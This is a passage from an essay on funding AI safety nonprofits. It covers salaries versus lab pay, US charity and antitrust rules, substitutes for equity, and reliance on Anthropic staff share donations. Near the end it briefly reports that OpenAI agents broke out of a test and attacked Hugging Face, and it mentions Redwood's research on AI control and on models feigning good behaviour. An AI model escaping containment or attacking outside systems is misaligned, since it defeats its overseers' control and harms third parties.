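Without a published rule, boards are free to set their own salaries but have to guess what Coefficient will accept. A cautious director might ask for $250,000 per researcher when Coefficient would have accepted $400,000, just as a modest applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund might have asked for too little. This would help explain the inconsistent salaries that Kidd found at organisations of similar size. Coefficient could reduce the guesswork by publishing the range of salaries in budgets it has recently approved, without naming the grantees.

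Coefficient's views matter beyond its own grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give.

*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, an essay about AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and work as claimed), asks funders to be more explicit about what they offer. It argues that experienced people reasonably want at least two years of job security, a role that will impress later employers, and pay comparable to total compensation elsewhere. A funder who wants a project to succeed should let it compete for staff on these terms, even when the funder wants to hire the same people. Funders can provide job security by making longer grants, which may cost them little if they would have renewed the shorter ones anyway. For someone leaving a permanent job at a lab,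 a three-year grant at $350,000 may well be more attractive than a one-year grant at $400,000.

### When grantees bid against each other

If two nonprofits have the same funder, a raise that looks worthwhile to one of them can be a waste of the funder's money. Suppose two such nonprofits, Alder and Birch, each have 20 researchers on $300,000. The funder agrees to pay for a raise to $400,000 for everyone at Alder, and four more researchers join. Alder's pay bill rises from $6 million to $9.6 million, an increase of $900,000 for each researcher it gains. But if all four came from Birch, the funder was already paying for them and has gained no researchers.

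| What Alder's raise does | Researchers at both, without and with the raise | Combined pay bill, without and with the raise | Funder's cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attracts four people from Birch | 40 → 40 | $12M → $14.4M | No one gained |
| Attracts two from Birch and two from labs | 40 → 42 | $12M → $15M | $1.5M |
| Attracts four from labs | 40 → 44 | $12M → $15.6M | $900,000 |
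| Attracts four from labs and keeps two who were about to leave for labs | 38 → 44 | $11.4M → $15.6M | $700,000 |

If all four come from Birch, the funder pays $2.4 million a year more for the same 40 people. Birch will then probably ask for a raise too. If the funder agrees, it will pay $16 million for what used to cost $12 million.

A move between grantees can be worthwhile, because some people will do much better work at Alder than at Birch. Birch may also be able to fill the four empty posts at the old salary. The two organisations would then have 44 researchers at a total cost of $15.6 million, the same as if Alder had hired from labs. The funder would in effect have paid for four new people at Birch, which is fine if Alder took junior staff whom Birch can easily replace. But if Alder took the people who ran Birch's research, Birch may be unable to use the beginners it hires.

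When AIM raised its own pay, a reader asked whether people who might have founded charities would now prefer a job at AIM, since many of the grants it arranges for new charities couldn't sensibly cover two founders' salaries of £90,000 each. AIM replied that many people drawn to its founder programme specifically want to be founders rather than staff, and that only four of its more than 20 staff had been through the programme. It also hoped that better pay would bring more people into both kinds of work. AIM's reply is plausible, but it had only just introduced the new policy, so the count of four mostly reflects decisions made under the old one.

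Funders can best protect themselves by asking which employers a raise is meant to compete with. A team that has lost three people to Anthropic in a year has a much stronger case for a raise than one that expects to hire from other nonprofits. A large funder is well placed to check, because it sees the budgets and staff lists of organisations that compete with each other. Smaller funders usually see only the nonprofit that applied to them, and aren't affected by the damage at Birch.

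### A common pay formula

*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why*, an essay about effective altruism organisations in general, argues for a shared salary rule to stop organisations bidding against each other. It argues that each organisation gains by paying more for good people, since their work is worth far more than their salaries. But when all the organisations do this, they mostly pay more for people that one of them would have hired anyway. New and poorly funded organisations suffer most because they can't keep up. The essay proposes that funders set a salary formula for each field or, failing that, that the organisations agree on one.

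The essay acknowledges that it relies on its author's impressions, and suggests an anonymous survey asking people which offers they had accepted and the lowest pay they would have taken. Its one concrete example is an office manager's job in New York advertised at $85,000–100,000, when the usual salary was about $55,000. A commenter pointed out that Google pays its office managers about $85,000, and that effective altruism organisations had been short of good operations staff for years. The claim that nonprofits pay above the market is wrong for AI safety researchers, because the labs are part of that market.

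A formula that held pay at both Alder and Birch to $300,000 would work quite well to stop them bidding against each other for staff, but both would keep losing people to OpenAI. If funders raised the common rate to $400,000 and four people joined from labs as a result, the combined pay bill would rise from $12 million to $17.6 million. Each additional researcher would then cost $1.4 million, compared with $900,000 if only Alder raised its pay and recruited the same four people.

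People would also struggle to agree on what to base the formula on. Another commenter listed eight possible bases for a salary, including the employee's needs, the market rate, the cost of finding a replacement, and the value of the work. They estimated that the same person might be paid anywhere from $40,000 to $400,000, depending on the basis used. Salaries at AIM and METR differ almost that widely.

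If the formula were a fixed amount, it would quickly become outdated. If it were a percentage of lab pay, every raise at Anthropic would push up salaries across the field, including for people Anthropic would never hire. Organisations could also dodge a central rule by promoting people to a higher grade or moving work to a company that the formula doesn't cover. If the formula is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake, whereas separate policies let people see what happens at different salaries.

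The Long-Term Future Fund's 70% was probably the closest thing to a common formula, since one funder applied it to many people, though managers could depart from it. A similar approach might work for nonprofits if a funder published a normal pay range for each type of job and asked grantees to justify going above it. An agreement on pay between the nonprofits themselves would raise problems under competition law, which the next section covers.

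### Fairness between causes

A researcher's salary at METR can look outrageous to someone who works in global health. A commenter from a health charity found it hard to accept spending $100,000 on one person's six months of AI safety work when the same money would treat more than 50,000 patients in rural Uganda. He thought the two sides disagreed about how to do the most good, not that either was acting in bad faith.

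His comparison is reasonable for a donor to make, but it is about whether to fund AI safety at all. If the research isn't worth $200,000 a year, a funder shouldn't pay $100,000 for it just because that seems more modest. If it is worth far more than $200,000, refusing to pay the researcher enough won't help anyone in Uganda unless the money goes there instead. AI safety researchers can also earn much more elsewhere than most health workers can, so they would give up more by accepting the same salary.

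A more serious objection is that high pay in AI safety draws people away from other causes. *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* warns that it may also lead them to convince themselves that the better-paid work is more important. Some commenters thought pay should draw people from other causes, since the most useful jobs should attract the most people. But this works only if funders are right about which jobs those are. A high salary may only mean that the organisation is rich, badly run or unable to fill the post.

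This objection applies much less to a machine learning researcher, who would usually work at a lab otherwise, than to a recruiter or an accountant who could work equally well for a malaria charity. A nonprofit can address most of the objection by basing salaries on lab pay only for people labs would hire.

### Public reputation

American charities have to disclose their highest salaries, and directors worry that donors will object. A person familiar with the Long-Term Future Fund's hiring said that fear of appearing corrupt made it hard to pay highly competitive salaries to anyone who handles charitable money. When Lightcone asked the public for donations, someone noticed that it had budgeted $1.4 million for six core staff, or about $230,000 each including payroll costs, and suggested that people in such a precarious organisation should halve their salaries.

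Some donors also see low pay as a sign of honesty. One said that if staff could clearly earn more elsewhere, he worried less that they would mislead him about how much good their charity did, though he said pay made up only about 2% of his decision. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, paid much less than the private sector for roughly this reason. But a charity can pay very well and still meet this donor's standard, since even METR's well-paid researchers could earn more at a lab.

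The risk depends largely on who funds the nonprofit. One with three large funders can explain its salaries to each of them, while one that relies on thousands of small donors has to persuade people who may only ever see the salary figure. It probably helps a nonprofit with many small donors to publish its pay policy alongside its salaries, because "We pay 70% of what our staff could earn elsewhere" is easier to defend than $230,000 on its own.

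### Funders who pay more than their grantees

A funder's own pay can make it harder for its grantees to keep their staff. A former chief economist at IDinsight, a nonprofit that studies development programmes, described a steady flow of its best people to funders such as GiveWell and Coefficient. He said this happens because foundations are less short of money than grantees and don't have to worry that a large salary will put off donors. He also thought giving money away was easier and more enjoyable than raising it, so he saw no need for funders to pay more than nonprofits to attract equally good people.

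When Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy, it advertised one of its roughly three most senior jobs with baseline pay of $453,068 in the San Francisco area, according to *Open Phil is hiring a leader for all global catastrophic risks*. The first commenter asked why the salary was so large. The organisation said it wanted pay to be neither the main reason to join nor the main reason to leave. It compared its pay with that of other foundations, universities and well-paying nonprofits, and by default aimed for the 75th percentile of a survey of large foundations.

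Funders usually answer the complaint by pointing to such comparisons. But as the economist noted, a salary that is normal for a foundation can still be far above what its grantees pay, and it is the grantees who lose staff. Coefficient's severance policy is a better answer. It now offers a modest payment to people who leave voluntarily, so that they feel less tied to their salaries. One of its grantmakers says several colleagues have since left for lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits, though it isn't clear how many would have left without the payment.

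The gap between funders' and nonprofits' pay may already have shrunk for AI safety researchers. METR now advertises salaries of up to $503,000, more than Open Philanthropy's baseline for that senior job. Most other nonprofits probably don't offer salaries above that baseline. Cutting grantmakers' pay would be an odd way to close the gap while the field is so short of grantmakers, and it wouldn't keep researchers from going to labs. A funder that regularly hires its grantees' best people has good evidence that its grants are too small to keep them.

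## What a charity may pay and what it can offer instead of shares

An American charity can legally pay a researcher $500,000, and probably much more. The law is stricter about pay for the people who run the charity, and strictest about nonprofits agreeing with each other on what to pay. Since 2026, pay above $1 million has also carried an extra tax, whoever receives it. A charity can't offer its staff shares in itself, so to compete with labs it has to offer something else or set up a company.

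### Reasonable pay

Section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code exempts charities from tax if they serve the public rather than private interests. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), written for the agency's staff, distinguishes two ways of breaking this rule. *Inurement* means that insiders, the people who control a charity, take its money for themselves, and the charity can lose its exemption over any amount. *Private benefit* covers gains to anyone, and a charity may allow a little of it as a by-product of useful work. A charity may pay insiders and other staff a reasonable salary, but an excessive salary for its director is a standard example of inurement.

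The IRS's *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* defines reasonable pay as the amount ordinarily paid for "like services by like enterprises (whether taxable or tax-exempt) under like circumstances". The test covers all compensation, including bonuses, severance and deferred pay.

Until the 1990s, when a charity overpaid a director, the IRS could generally respond only by revoking the charity's exemption. Section 4958 of the tax code now lets it tax the director instead. The section applies to anyone who has had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, and to their close relatives. Board members, chief executives and finance directors always count as having such influence. Founders and people who run a large part of the charity's work may count, depending on the facts.

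Most researchers probably fall outside section 4958, however well a nonprofit pays them. This is more likely if they make no management decisions and their supervisor isn't an insider. Their status is less clear at a nonprofit of ten people, where most researchers report to the director, who is an insider.

Suppose a director earns $900,000 for work that would reasonably pay $700,000. Under the rates in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*, the director owes 25% of the excess, or $50,000, and has to return the $200,000 with interest. A director who doesn't return it in time owes a further 200%, or $400,000. Board members who knowingly approved the salary can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 between them.

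A director hired from outside has some extra protection, because the section 4958 tax doesn't apply to fixed payments under a person's first contract with a charity. A nonprofit could hire a lab's research chief on an agreed salary without exposing them to this tax. But if the charity can end the contract freely, as most American employers can, the IRS treats it as a new contract from the earliest date the charity could have ended it. A substantial raise also makes it a new contract.

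The rules are stricter for money from a donor-advised fund. If a lab employee gives shares to such a fund and then recommends a grant from it to pay for their own research, the whole grant counts as excess, even if the salary is modest.

### Whether a board can use lab pay as a comparison

A board can make its decisions on pay much harder to challenge by following three steps in the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption*:

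1. People with no conflict of interest approve the pay in advance.
2. Before deciding, they obtain suitable data on comparable jobs and rely on it.
3. They promptly record the terms, the data, who voted and the reasons.

The IRS must then presume that the pay is reasonable unless it finds evidence strong enough to outweigh the board's data. A board can legally skip the steps, but it then loses the presumption.

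The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists data a board can use, including pay for comparable jobs at "similarly situated organizations, both taxable and tax-exempt", and written offers from "similar institutions" that want to hire the same person. A board may therefore look at companies as well as charities. The regulations don't settle whether a frontier lab is similar enough to a nonprofit with 50 staff, and there seems to be no public ruling on this.

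The case for using lab pay as a benchmark is strongest for researchers, since METR and Anthropic advertise similar jobs to many of the same people. A written offer from Anthropic would be even better evidence. The case is weaker for directors, because running a charity with 50 staff isn't much like running a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The comparison also has to be specific. In one of the regulations' examples, a university's board sets its president's pay using a national survey in which the best-paid presidents earn seven times as much as the worst-paid. The survey isn't good enough, because it doesn't separate universities by size or location. A safety nonprofit that justified a salary by pointing to Meta's largest offers would have the same problem.

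Because the test covers the whole package, a board can argue that it should count a lab's shares when deciding how much cash to pay. It can't count later gains, since the IRS judges a fixed salary by the facts at signing. In the earlier example, a lab offers $400,000 in salary and $400,000 a year in shares, so the board would compare its salary with $800,000, not with the $2.52 million the package was worth after the shares rose. A careful board would use a lower figure, because cash is worth more than shares that staff may be unable to sell. Nobody seems to have tested this argument either.

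### Pay above $1 million

Under Section 4960, a nonprofit pays a 21% tax on any amount above $1 million that it pays an employee in a year. The tax used to cover only a nonprofit's five best-paid employees and anyone who had been among them before. For tax years that begin after 31 December 2025, it covers every employee, as the IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026) explains. The IRS plans to keep some exceptions, such as one for people who work only a few hours for the charity.

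A nonprofit that matched a senior researcher's $1.5 million lab package in cash would also owe $105,000 in tax. Under the old rules, a nonprofit with ten such researchers would initially have owed the tax on only five of them. It would now owe the tax on all ten, or $1.05 million a year. The tax makes very high pay more expensive without forbidding it, and does not affect nonprofits paying METR's published salaries.

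British law sets no cap on what a charity may pay its staff and has no equivalent of section 4960. Trustees must be able to justify salaries as being in the charity's interests, and larger charities must publish how many employees earn more than £60,000, in bands of £10,000. Trustees usually work unpaid, and a charity needs specific legal authority to pay them. This can be awkward for a founder who wants both a board seat and a researcher's salary.

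### Agreements between employers

A nonprofit may match the salaries in METR's job adverts, but it is not allowed to agree with METR on what both will pay. American competition law treats such an agreement as price-fixing. In guidelines issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department (2025) warned that employers who fix wages or agree not to hire each other's staff may face criminal charges. Such an agreement can be illegal even if it harms no workers, according to HR Dive.

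Nonprofits have no general exemption from antitrust law. The guidelines cite the Supreme Court's *Alston* decision against the National Collegiate Athletic Association, a nonprofit that had limited what colleges could offer student athletes. The FTC has little power over charities, but the Justice Department, the states and workers can sue.

The guidelines could change. *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (Kozol, 2025) reports that the FTC approved them by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against them, was chairing the FTC by February 2026, when the agencies asked for views on new guidance about how competitors may work together. That inquiry covers information sharing and collaboration on labour, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). New guidance could change what the agencies choose to pursue, but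 it wouldn't make wage-fixing legal.

If nonprofits agreed among themselves on the common pay formula described in the previous section, they would be doing roughly what the law forbids. A funder's own guideline is less risky, but how much less depends on how the funder uses it.

| What the funder does | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Decides alone what salaries its grants will cover | Low |
| Publishes old salary ranges without naming grantees | Fairly low |
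| Tells one nonprofit what another plans to pay | High |
| Gets nonprofits to promise each other to follow one scale | High |
| Agrees with other funders on a maximum salary | Probably high |

These ratings are inferences from the guidelines, since no court seems to have ruled on a charitable funder's salary guideline. The third row resembles an example HR Dive describes, in which poultry companies exchange information about current and future wages through a consultancy. The guidelines also warn franchisors, such as fast-food chains, not to organise agreements among their franchisees not to hire each other's workers. A funder may tire of paying for Alder to recruit from Birch, but asking them not to recruit each other's staff is probably the clearest way for a funder to break the law.

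Another reason for Coefficient Giving to be careful is that it hires from the same pool as its grantees. If it agreed with them on pay, a court could treat it as a competing employer rather than an outside funder.

Sharing salary data has also become riskier. In 2023 the agencies withdrew their guidance on which forms of sharing they would normally not challenge, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Employment Law Guidelines* (2025). A funder can still reduce the risk by having an independent firm collect the figures, waiting until they are some months old, and publishing only averages across many employers.

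### What nonprofits can offer instead

Suppose a nonprofit has 20 researchers on $400,000 each and wants to offer something other than a general raise. The amounts below are hypothetical.

| Offer | Cost | Reason for leaving it addresses | Use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 bonus for each year a person stays | $2M a year | A better offer from a lab | No published scheme found |
| The same money, paid after four years | $8M in the fourth year | The same, with a stronger reason to stay | No published scheme found |
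| Three-year grant instead of a one-year grant | Less freedom for the funder | Job insecurity | Epoch AI's three-year grant |
| $150,000 of computing per researcher | $3M a year | Better equipment at labs | Coefficient encourages bigger requests |
| $30,000 each to relocate five recruits | $150,000 once | The cost of moving | METR offers relocation support |
| $400,000 more for each of three research leads | $1.2M a year | Very large senior offers | METR may exceed its range for exceptional people |
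| Hiring in places with few lab jobs | Possibly a saving | Constant offers from labs | A fund's grant for a group in Buenos Aires |

A bonus paid after four years comes closest to imitating shares, because people who leave early lose it. But a nonprofit on a two-year grant can't credibly promise money in the fourth year unless it sets the cash aside. A lab that badly wants someone can also reimburse them for the lost bonus. The lump sum can also trigger the tax on high pay. A research lead on $700,000 who receives $400,000 at once earns $1.1 million that year, so the nonprofit owes $21,000 in tax. It would owe nothing if it spread the bonus over the four years at $100,000 a year.

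Delayed bonuses may also keep the wrong people, because they give a researcher who has stopped believing in the work a reason to stay until the money arrives. Coefficient pays people who leave voluntarily because it wants to avoid this, so it might not want to fund bonuses for staying at its grantees.

Longer grants are probably the best value. A three-year grant for these salaries commits the funder to $16 million more than a one-year grant. If there is a one-in-five chance the funder would otherwise have stopped after the first year, the expected cost of the longer commitment is $3.2 million, or about $53,000 per researcher per year. The true cost is lower because the researchers would still do some useful work. A longer grant may persuade someone with a mortgage to join, though it won't keep someone who wants a lab's shares.

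Computing power has a legal advantage over salary. Chips used only for the charity's work aren't pay, so they don't count in judging whether a researcher's pay is reasonable or exceeds the $1 million threshold.

Housing support has no such advantage. If a charity lends a director $1 million interest-free when a fair rate would be 5%, the $50,000 of interest it gives up each year counts as pay. Several court cases in which charities lost their exemption also involved interest-free loans to insiders, so the board should set proper terms and security. For ordinary staff, a cheap loan can still be worthwhile because the charity gets its money back. Relocation support is simpler, though it helps more with recruiting people than with keeping them.

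Ordinary benefits may do more for people with families. METR offers 21 weeks of parental leave and matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary. For a researcher on METR's minimum salary, the full match is worth nearly $23,000 a year. Labs offer good benefits too, so METR's probably only remove a reason to turn down its offers.

Of the offers in the table, only higher pay for a few research leads comes close to closing the largest gap, the one in total compensation for senior staff. Leads paid $800,000 would still be below the $1 million threshold.

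A nonprofit could avoid competing with labs by hiring where they recruit less, such as in cities without a lab office, or from universities and security firms whose staff labs seldom approach. London is a poor choice because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. The nonprofit would pay for more travel and supervision, and its best recruits could still move to a lab once they had become well known.

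### Becoming a company

OpenAI is the best-known case of a nonprofit that turned to a company structure. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a large stake.

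OpenAI was under strong commercial pressure when it restructured. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to cut its promised investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure. OpenAI also gave up its earlier cap on investors' returns. OpenAI needed far more capital than a safety nonprofit would. A small research company might therefore get easier terms, but its investors would still want to be able to sell their shares at a profit.

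Starting as a company is easier than converting a charity into one. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, is a public benefit corporation and can give its staff shares. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. The money lets Goodfire do safety-relevant research without relying on grants, but Anthropic now has a financial interest in a company whose research may affect how people judge Anthropic's models.

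A start-up's shares may also be worth far less than a lab's. To match $400,000 a year in lab shares over four years, a start-up worth $200 million would have to give a researcher 0.8% of the company. Doing this for twenty researchers would take 16%, and the shares could easily become worthless. A start-up is most attractive to people who expect it to grow a great deal, so it may select for optimism about its business as much as for commitment to safety.

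Companies will pay for safety tools that make models more reliable, but few will pay for research on dangers that may be years away. A company that tests models for labs also has a reason not to upset its customers.

Staying a charity doesn't fully solve this problem. The IRS guide cites a 1968 ruling that an organisation mainly testing drugs for pharmaceutical companies didn't qualify as a charity. A nonprofit that mainly tested models for labs might face a similar objection, although it would have a better case if it chose its own tests and published the results.

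A charity can also own a company, or work alongside one that its staff have founded. It can't use grants to build a valuable tool and then give it to a company whose shares its directors own, because that would be inurement. The company has to pay a fair price for the tool, in cash or in shares that belong to the charity.

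## Depending on donations from lab employees' shares

Anthropic's staff may soon donate more shares than AI safety nonprofits know how to use. Charities can't pay their own staff in shares, but these donations would make higher salaries much easier to afford. They would also tie those salaries to the share price of a company that some of the nonprofits are supposed to scrutinise.

### How shares become a salary

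Suppose a researcher accepted a job at Anthropic in June 2024. Their shares *vest* over several years, so the researcher comes to own them in stages by staying in the job. They give 10,000 vested shares, worth $83 each, to a donor-advised fund. Anthropic adds another 10,000, so the account holds $1.66 million, and the fund sells the shares. The researcher then recommends a grant to a safety nonprofit, and the fund pays it after checking that the nonprofit qualifies. The $1.66 million is enough to employ four researchers at $400,000 each for a year.

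The researcher could sell the shares and donate the cash, but American donors who give shares that have risen in value generally avoid the tax they would owe on selling them. Either way, somebody has to buy the shares before the money can fund a salary. If the company is private, that usually means waiting for a stock-market listing or a *tender offer*, an arranged sale in which employees may sell some of their shares.

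Under the terms of Anthropic's match, quoted in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, staff whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later get a match of one non-voting share for each share they give. Earlier staff reportedly get three. A TechCrunch estimate, which Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, gives some indirect support for the higher rate. It puts employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's matches at $53 billion, or $2.30 for every dollar pledged, which would be impossible if everyone were on the one-for-one rate. At the three-for-one rate, the same 10,000 shares would become $3.32 million and pay eight researchers.

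Anthropic employees were already donating large amounts of stock before the company went public. According to Protos, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees donated in August 2026, and settled it with about 28 million shares. The employees' own donations were worth about $2 billion if all were matched one for one, or about $670 million if all were matched three for one. Donations and match together were therefore worth between $2.7 billion and $4 billion, compared with the roughly $570 million that Manifund's bulletin lists for all of AI safety in 2025. Nobody seems to have published how much of the August money is meant for AI safety, or how much is still in donor-advised funds.

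### When staff can sell

In mid-February 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Less than two weeks later it opened a tender offer in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer describes this as their first chance to sell, but that seems to be wrong, because The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* had reported a buyback in 2025, when the company was worth $61.5 billion. In that buyback, staff who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to a fifth of their shares, for no more than $2 million each.

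Protos describes a tender offer in April 2026 at $25.91 a share. This was probably the same sale, since the price matches February's. Anyone who sold received less than a third of the November price. Transformer reports that buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell, and a donor who expects the price to keep rising has a reason to give later. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new diseases, argued that other donors should give sooner, because a dollar is worth more to charities now if a great deal of money will reach them next year.

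Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83 a share, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 but closed only 17% above the offer price, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Faisal reports that they fell 13% on the second day, which would have left them barely above $83.

Employees can't sell all their shares at once because Anthropic is releasing them in stages. The dates below come from Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

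| Who | How much they may sell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Most employees | 10% of their shares | 19 November 2026 |
| Most employees | Another 35% | After the first results as a listed company, early in 2027 |
| Most employees | The rest | Later, under sales plans fixed in advance |
| The seven founders | Up to 29% | By about mid-May 2027 |
| The seven founders | The rest | By about mid-November 2027 |

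Gifts are similarly delayed. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). When staff use the sales plans, they will have to choose the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will then have to wait 60 days. A nonprofit that hires people in January because an Anthropic donor has promised to help may not receive the money until the summer.

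OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March, according to Ruwitch (2026). In early September Smith still expected it to list this year, but it doesn't seem to have listed by the time Anthropic did, so it is too early to say when its employees could sell their shares on the open market.

### What the founders have pledged

All seven of Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated what these pledges might be worth, using a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. At a valuation of $380 billion, 80% of one founder's stake is roughly $5.4 billion, and the seven pledges total $37.8 billion. The same method gives about $97 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion.

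| Anthropic's valuation | Stake per founder | Total pledged by the seven |
|---|---|---|
| $380 billion (February 2026) | 1.8% | $37.8 billion |
| $965 billion (May 2026) | 1.8% | $97 billion |
| $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | About 1.3% | $112 billion |

The last row uses Pollard's figure of $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that each founder owns about 1.3% rather than 1.8%. New shares probably explain much of the difference. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives about 14.7 billion shares in February and 18.1 billion in November, an increase that would shrink a 1.8% stake to less than 1.5%. The $97 billion figure for May is therefore probably too high, and $80–90 billion seems more likely.

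None of these totals is a forecast of AI safety grants, because nonprofits can't collect on a public promise to give. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits a publication about philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy. But he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, since they could hardly spend or bequeath their entire fortunes.

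Much of the money will also go to other causes. Transformer expects some of it to reach malaria charities and political campaigns. Pollard reports that at least one founder is about to give to a government savings programme for American children. Even money already in a donor-advised fund can stay there for years, because American law sets no deadline for paying it out.

This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If 5% of the $112 billion went to AI safety over 20 years, the field would get $280 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to it in 2026. If 20% went to it over ten years, the field would get $2.2 billion a year, more than twice Coefficient's expected commitment.

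Anthropic has separately committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Faisal estimates that stake would be worth roughly $80 billion if the shares trade at about $95. The money would come from the company rather than its employees, so a nonprofit that refuses donations from labs would presumably refuse it.

### When lab shares rise or fall

When a lab's share price rises, its employees can donate more, but they would also lose more by leaving for a nonprofit. Anthropic's share price rose almost sixfold between September 2025 and the listing, from $14.10 to the offer price of $83. A donor's 10,000 shares would have risen in value from $141,000 to $830,000, and the value of the shares still owed to a researcher who joined at the lower price would have risen by the same multiple.

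Suppose donors give a nonprofit 100,000 lab shares every year. The researchers it hopes to recruit each earn $400,000 plus 5,000 shares a year at the lab.

| Share price | Yearly gifts | Lab pay per researcher | Researchers the gifts cover at lab pay | Researchers the gifts cover at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $4M | $600,000 | 6.7 | 10 |
| $80 | $8M | $800,000 | 10 | 20 |
| $160 | $16M | $1.2M | 13.3 | 40 |

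When the share price doubles from $80 to $160, the gifts double too, but a nonprofit that matches the lab's higher pay can employ only a third more researchers. If it keeps paying $400,000, it can afford twice as many, though fewer people at the lab will be willing to move. The trade-off is easier with people who haven't yet joined a lab, since they haven't gained from the rise in the share price.

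The listing may also make lab offers more attractive at any given share price, because the shares will be easier to sell. In September, Anthropic's board valued the shares at about $71 each after applying a discount because they were hard to sell.

A fall in the share price does more damage to a nonprofit, because it must pay the same salaries with fewer donations. Suppose a nonprofit employs 25 researchers at $400,000 each, a payroll of $10 million, and gets 60% of that from lab employees' shares. If the price halves and the donors give the same number of shares as before, their gifts fall from $6 million to $3 million, a loss equal to the salaries of 7.5 researchers.

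A nonprofit can end up in the same position without a crash. Suppose the shares double, raising the gifts to $12 million, and the board gives everyone a 30% raise, which brings the payroll to $13 million. If the share price then returns to where it started, the nonprofit's income returns to $10 million, $3 million less than its payroll.

Lab staff also have less to lose by leaving when their shares fall. A nonprofit could then hire researchers who had been far too expensive, but only if it had saved money while share prices were high.

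### The comparison with FTX

The field has suddenly lost a major source of money before. In 2022 many nonprofits were relying on the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. Nonprofits never received promised grants they had planned around, and some had to return money they already had. Dustin Moskovitz, another of the field's largest funders, also became much poorer in 2022, when Meta, the source of his fortune, lost more than half its market value.

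Kaufman argues that Anthropic money is safer because its employees earned their shares legitimately and nobody could demand the donations back, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. That seems right, and demands for repayment were among the worst features of the FTX collapse. Anthropic also has a real product and substantial revenue, although Gulf News reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. If a listed company's share price falls, donors' shares usually keep some value, whereas the Future Fund's promises became worthless within days.

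Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so no single person's disgrace or change of heart would matter as much as Bankman-Fried's did. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. But a nonprofit with 50 donors at Anthropic is much less diversified than it looks. If the shares fall by half, all 50 become poorer at once, and so do the donors of every other nonprofit it might ask for help.

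### Reserves and longer grants

Donors can protect a nonprofit from most of this risk by having their donor-advised fund sell the shares soon after receiving them. In the example, the fund could sell $18 million of shares at once and set aside the cash for three annual grants of $6 million. If the share price halved a month later, the nonprofit would have three years to find other money. A signed grant agreement would be safer still, because a donor who has only put cash in the fund can decide to support someone else.

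A donor who got this protection by selling in the spring tender offer and setting the cash aside missed a threefold rise in the share price. Many employees think the shares are still undervalued, so they may prefer to keep them and give a little from them each year. That is a reasonable bet for a donor, but a nonprofit with a fixed payroll would usually do better with the cash.

A nonprofit can also build a reserve of its own. In the example, a $3 million reserve would make up for one year of halved gifts. But the same money could pay 7.5 researchers for a year, and donors may wonder why a charity with millions in the bank needs more. If the share price doesn't recover, the reserve only gives the nonprofit time to raise money elsewhere or shrink by not replacing people who leave. It makes sense to spend share donations first on things that are easy to cut, such as computing power, and to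 pay salaries from steadier grants where possible.

### How far other funders depend on the labs

Many of the steadier grants come from Coefficient Giving, and important safety work can depend on them, as it does at Redwood Research. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to help investigate. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient gave Redwood the $36 million in November 2025 for work on controlling AI models and on models that only pretend to be well-behaved. Berger told Smith that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

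TNW argues that independent scrutiny of the labs is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI shares crash, the money for checking AI systems shrinks too, perhaps just when the checks are most needed. For Redwood this is still an exaggeration, because most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook shares, not lab shares. That may soon change, because Coefficient now invites outside donors who can give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Anthropic's employees are among the most likely to accept.

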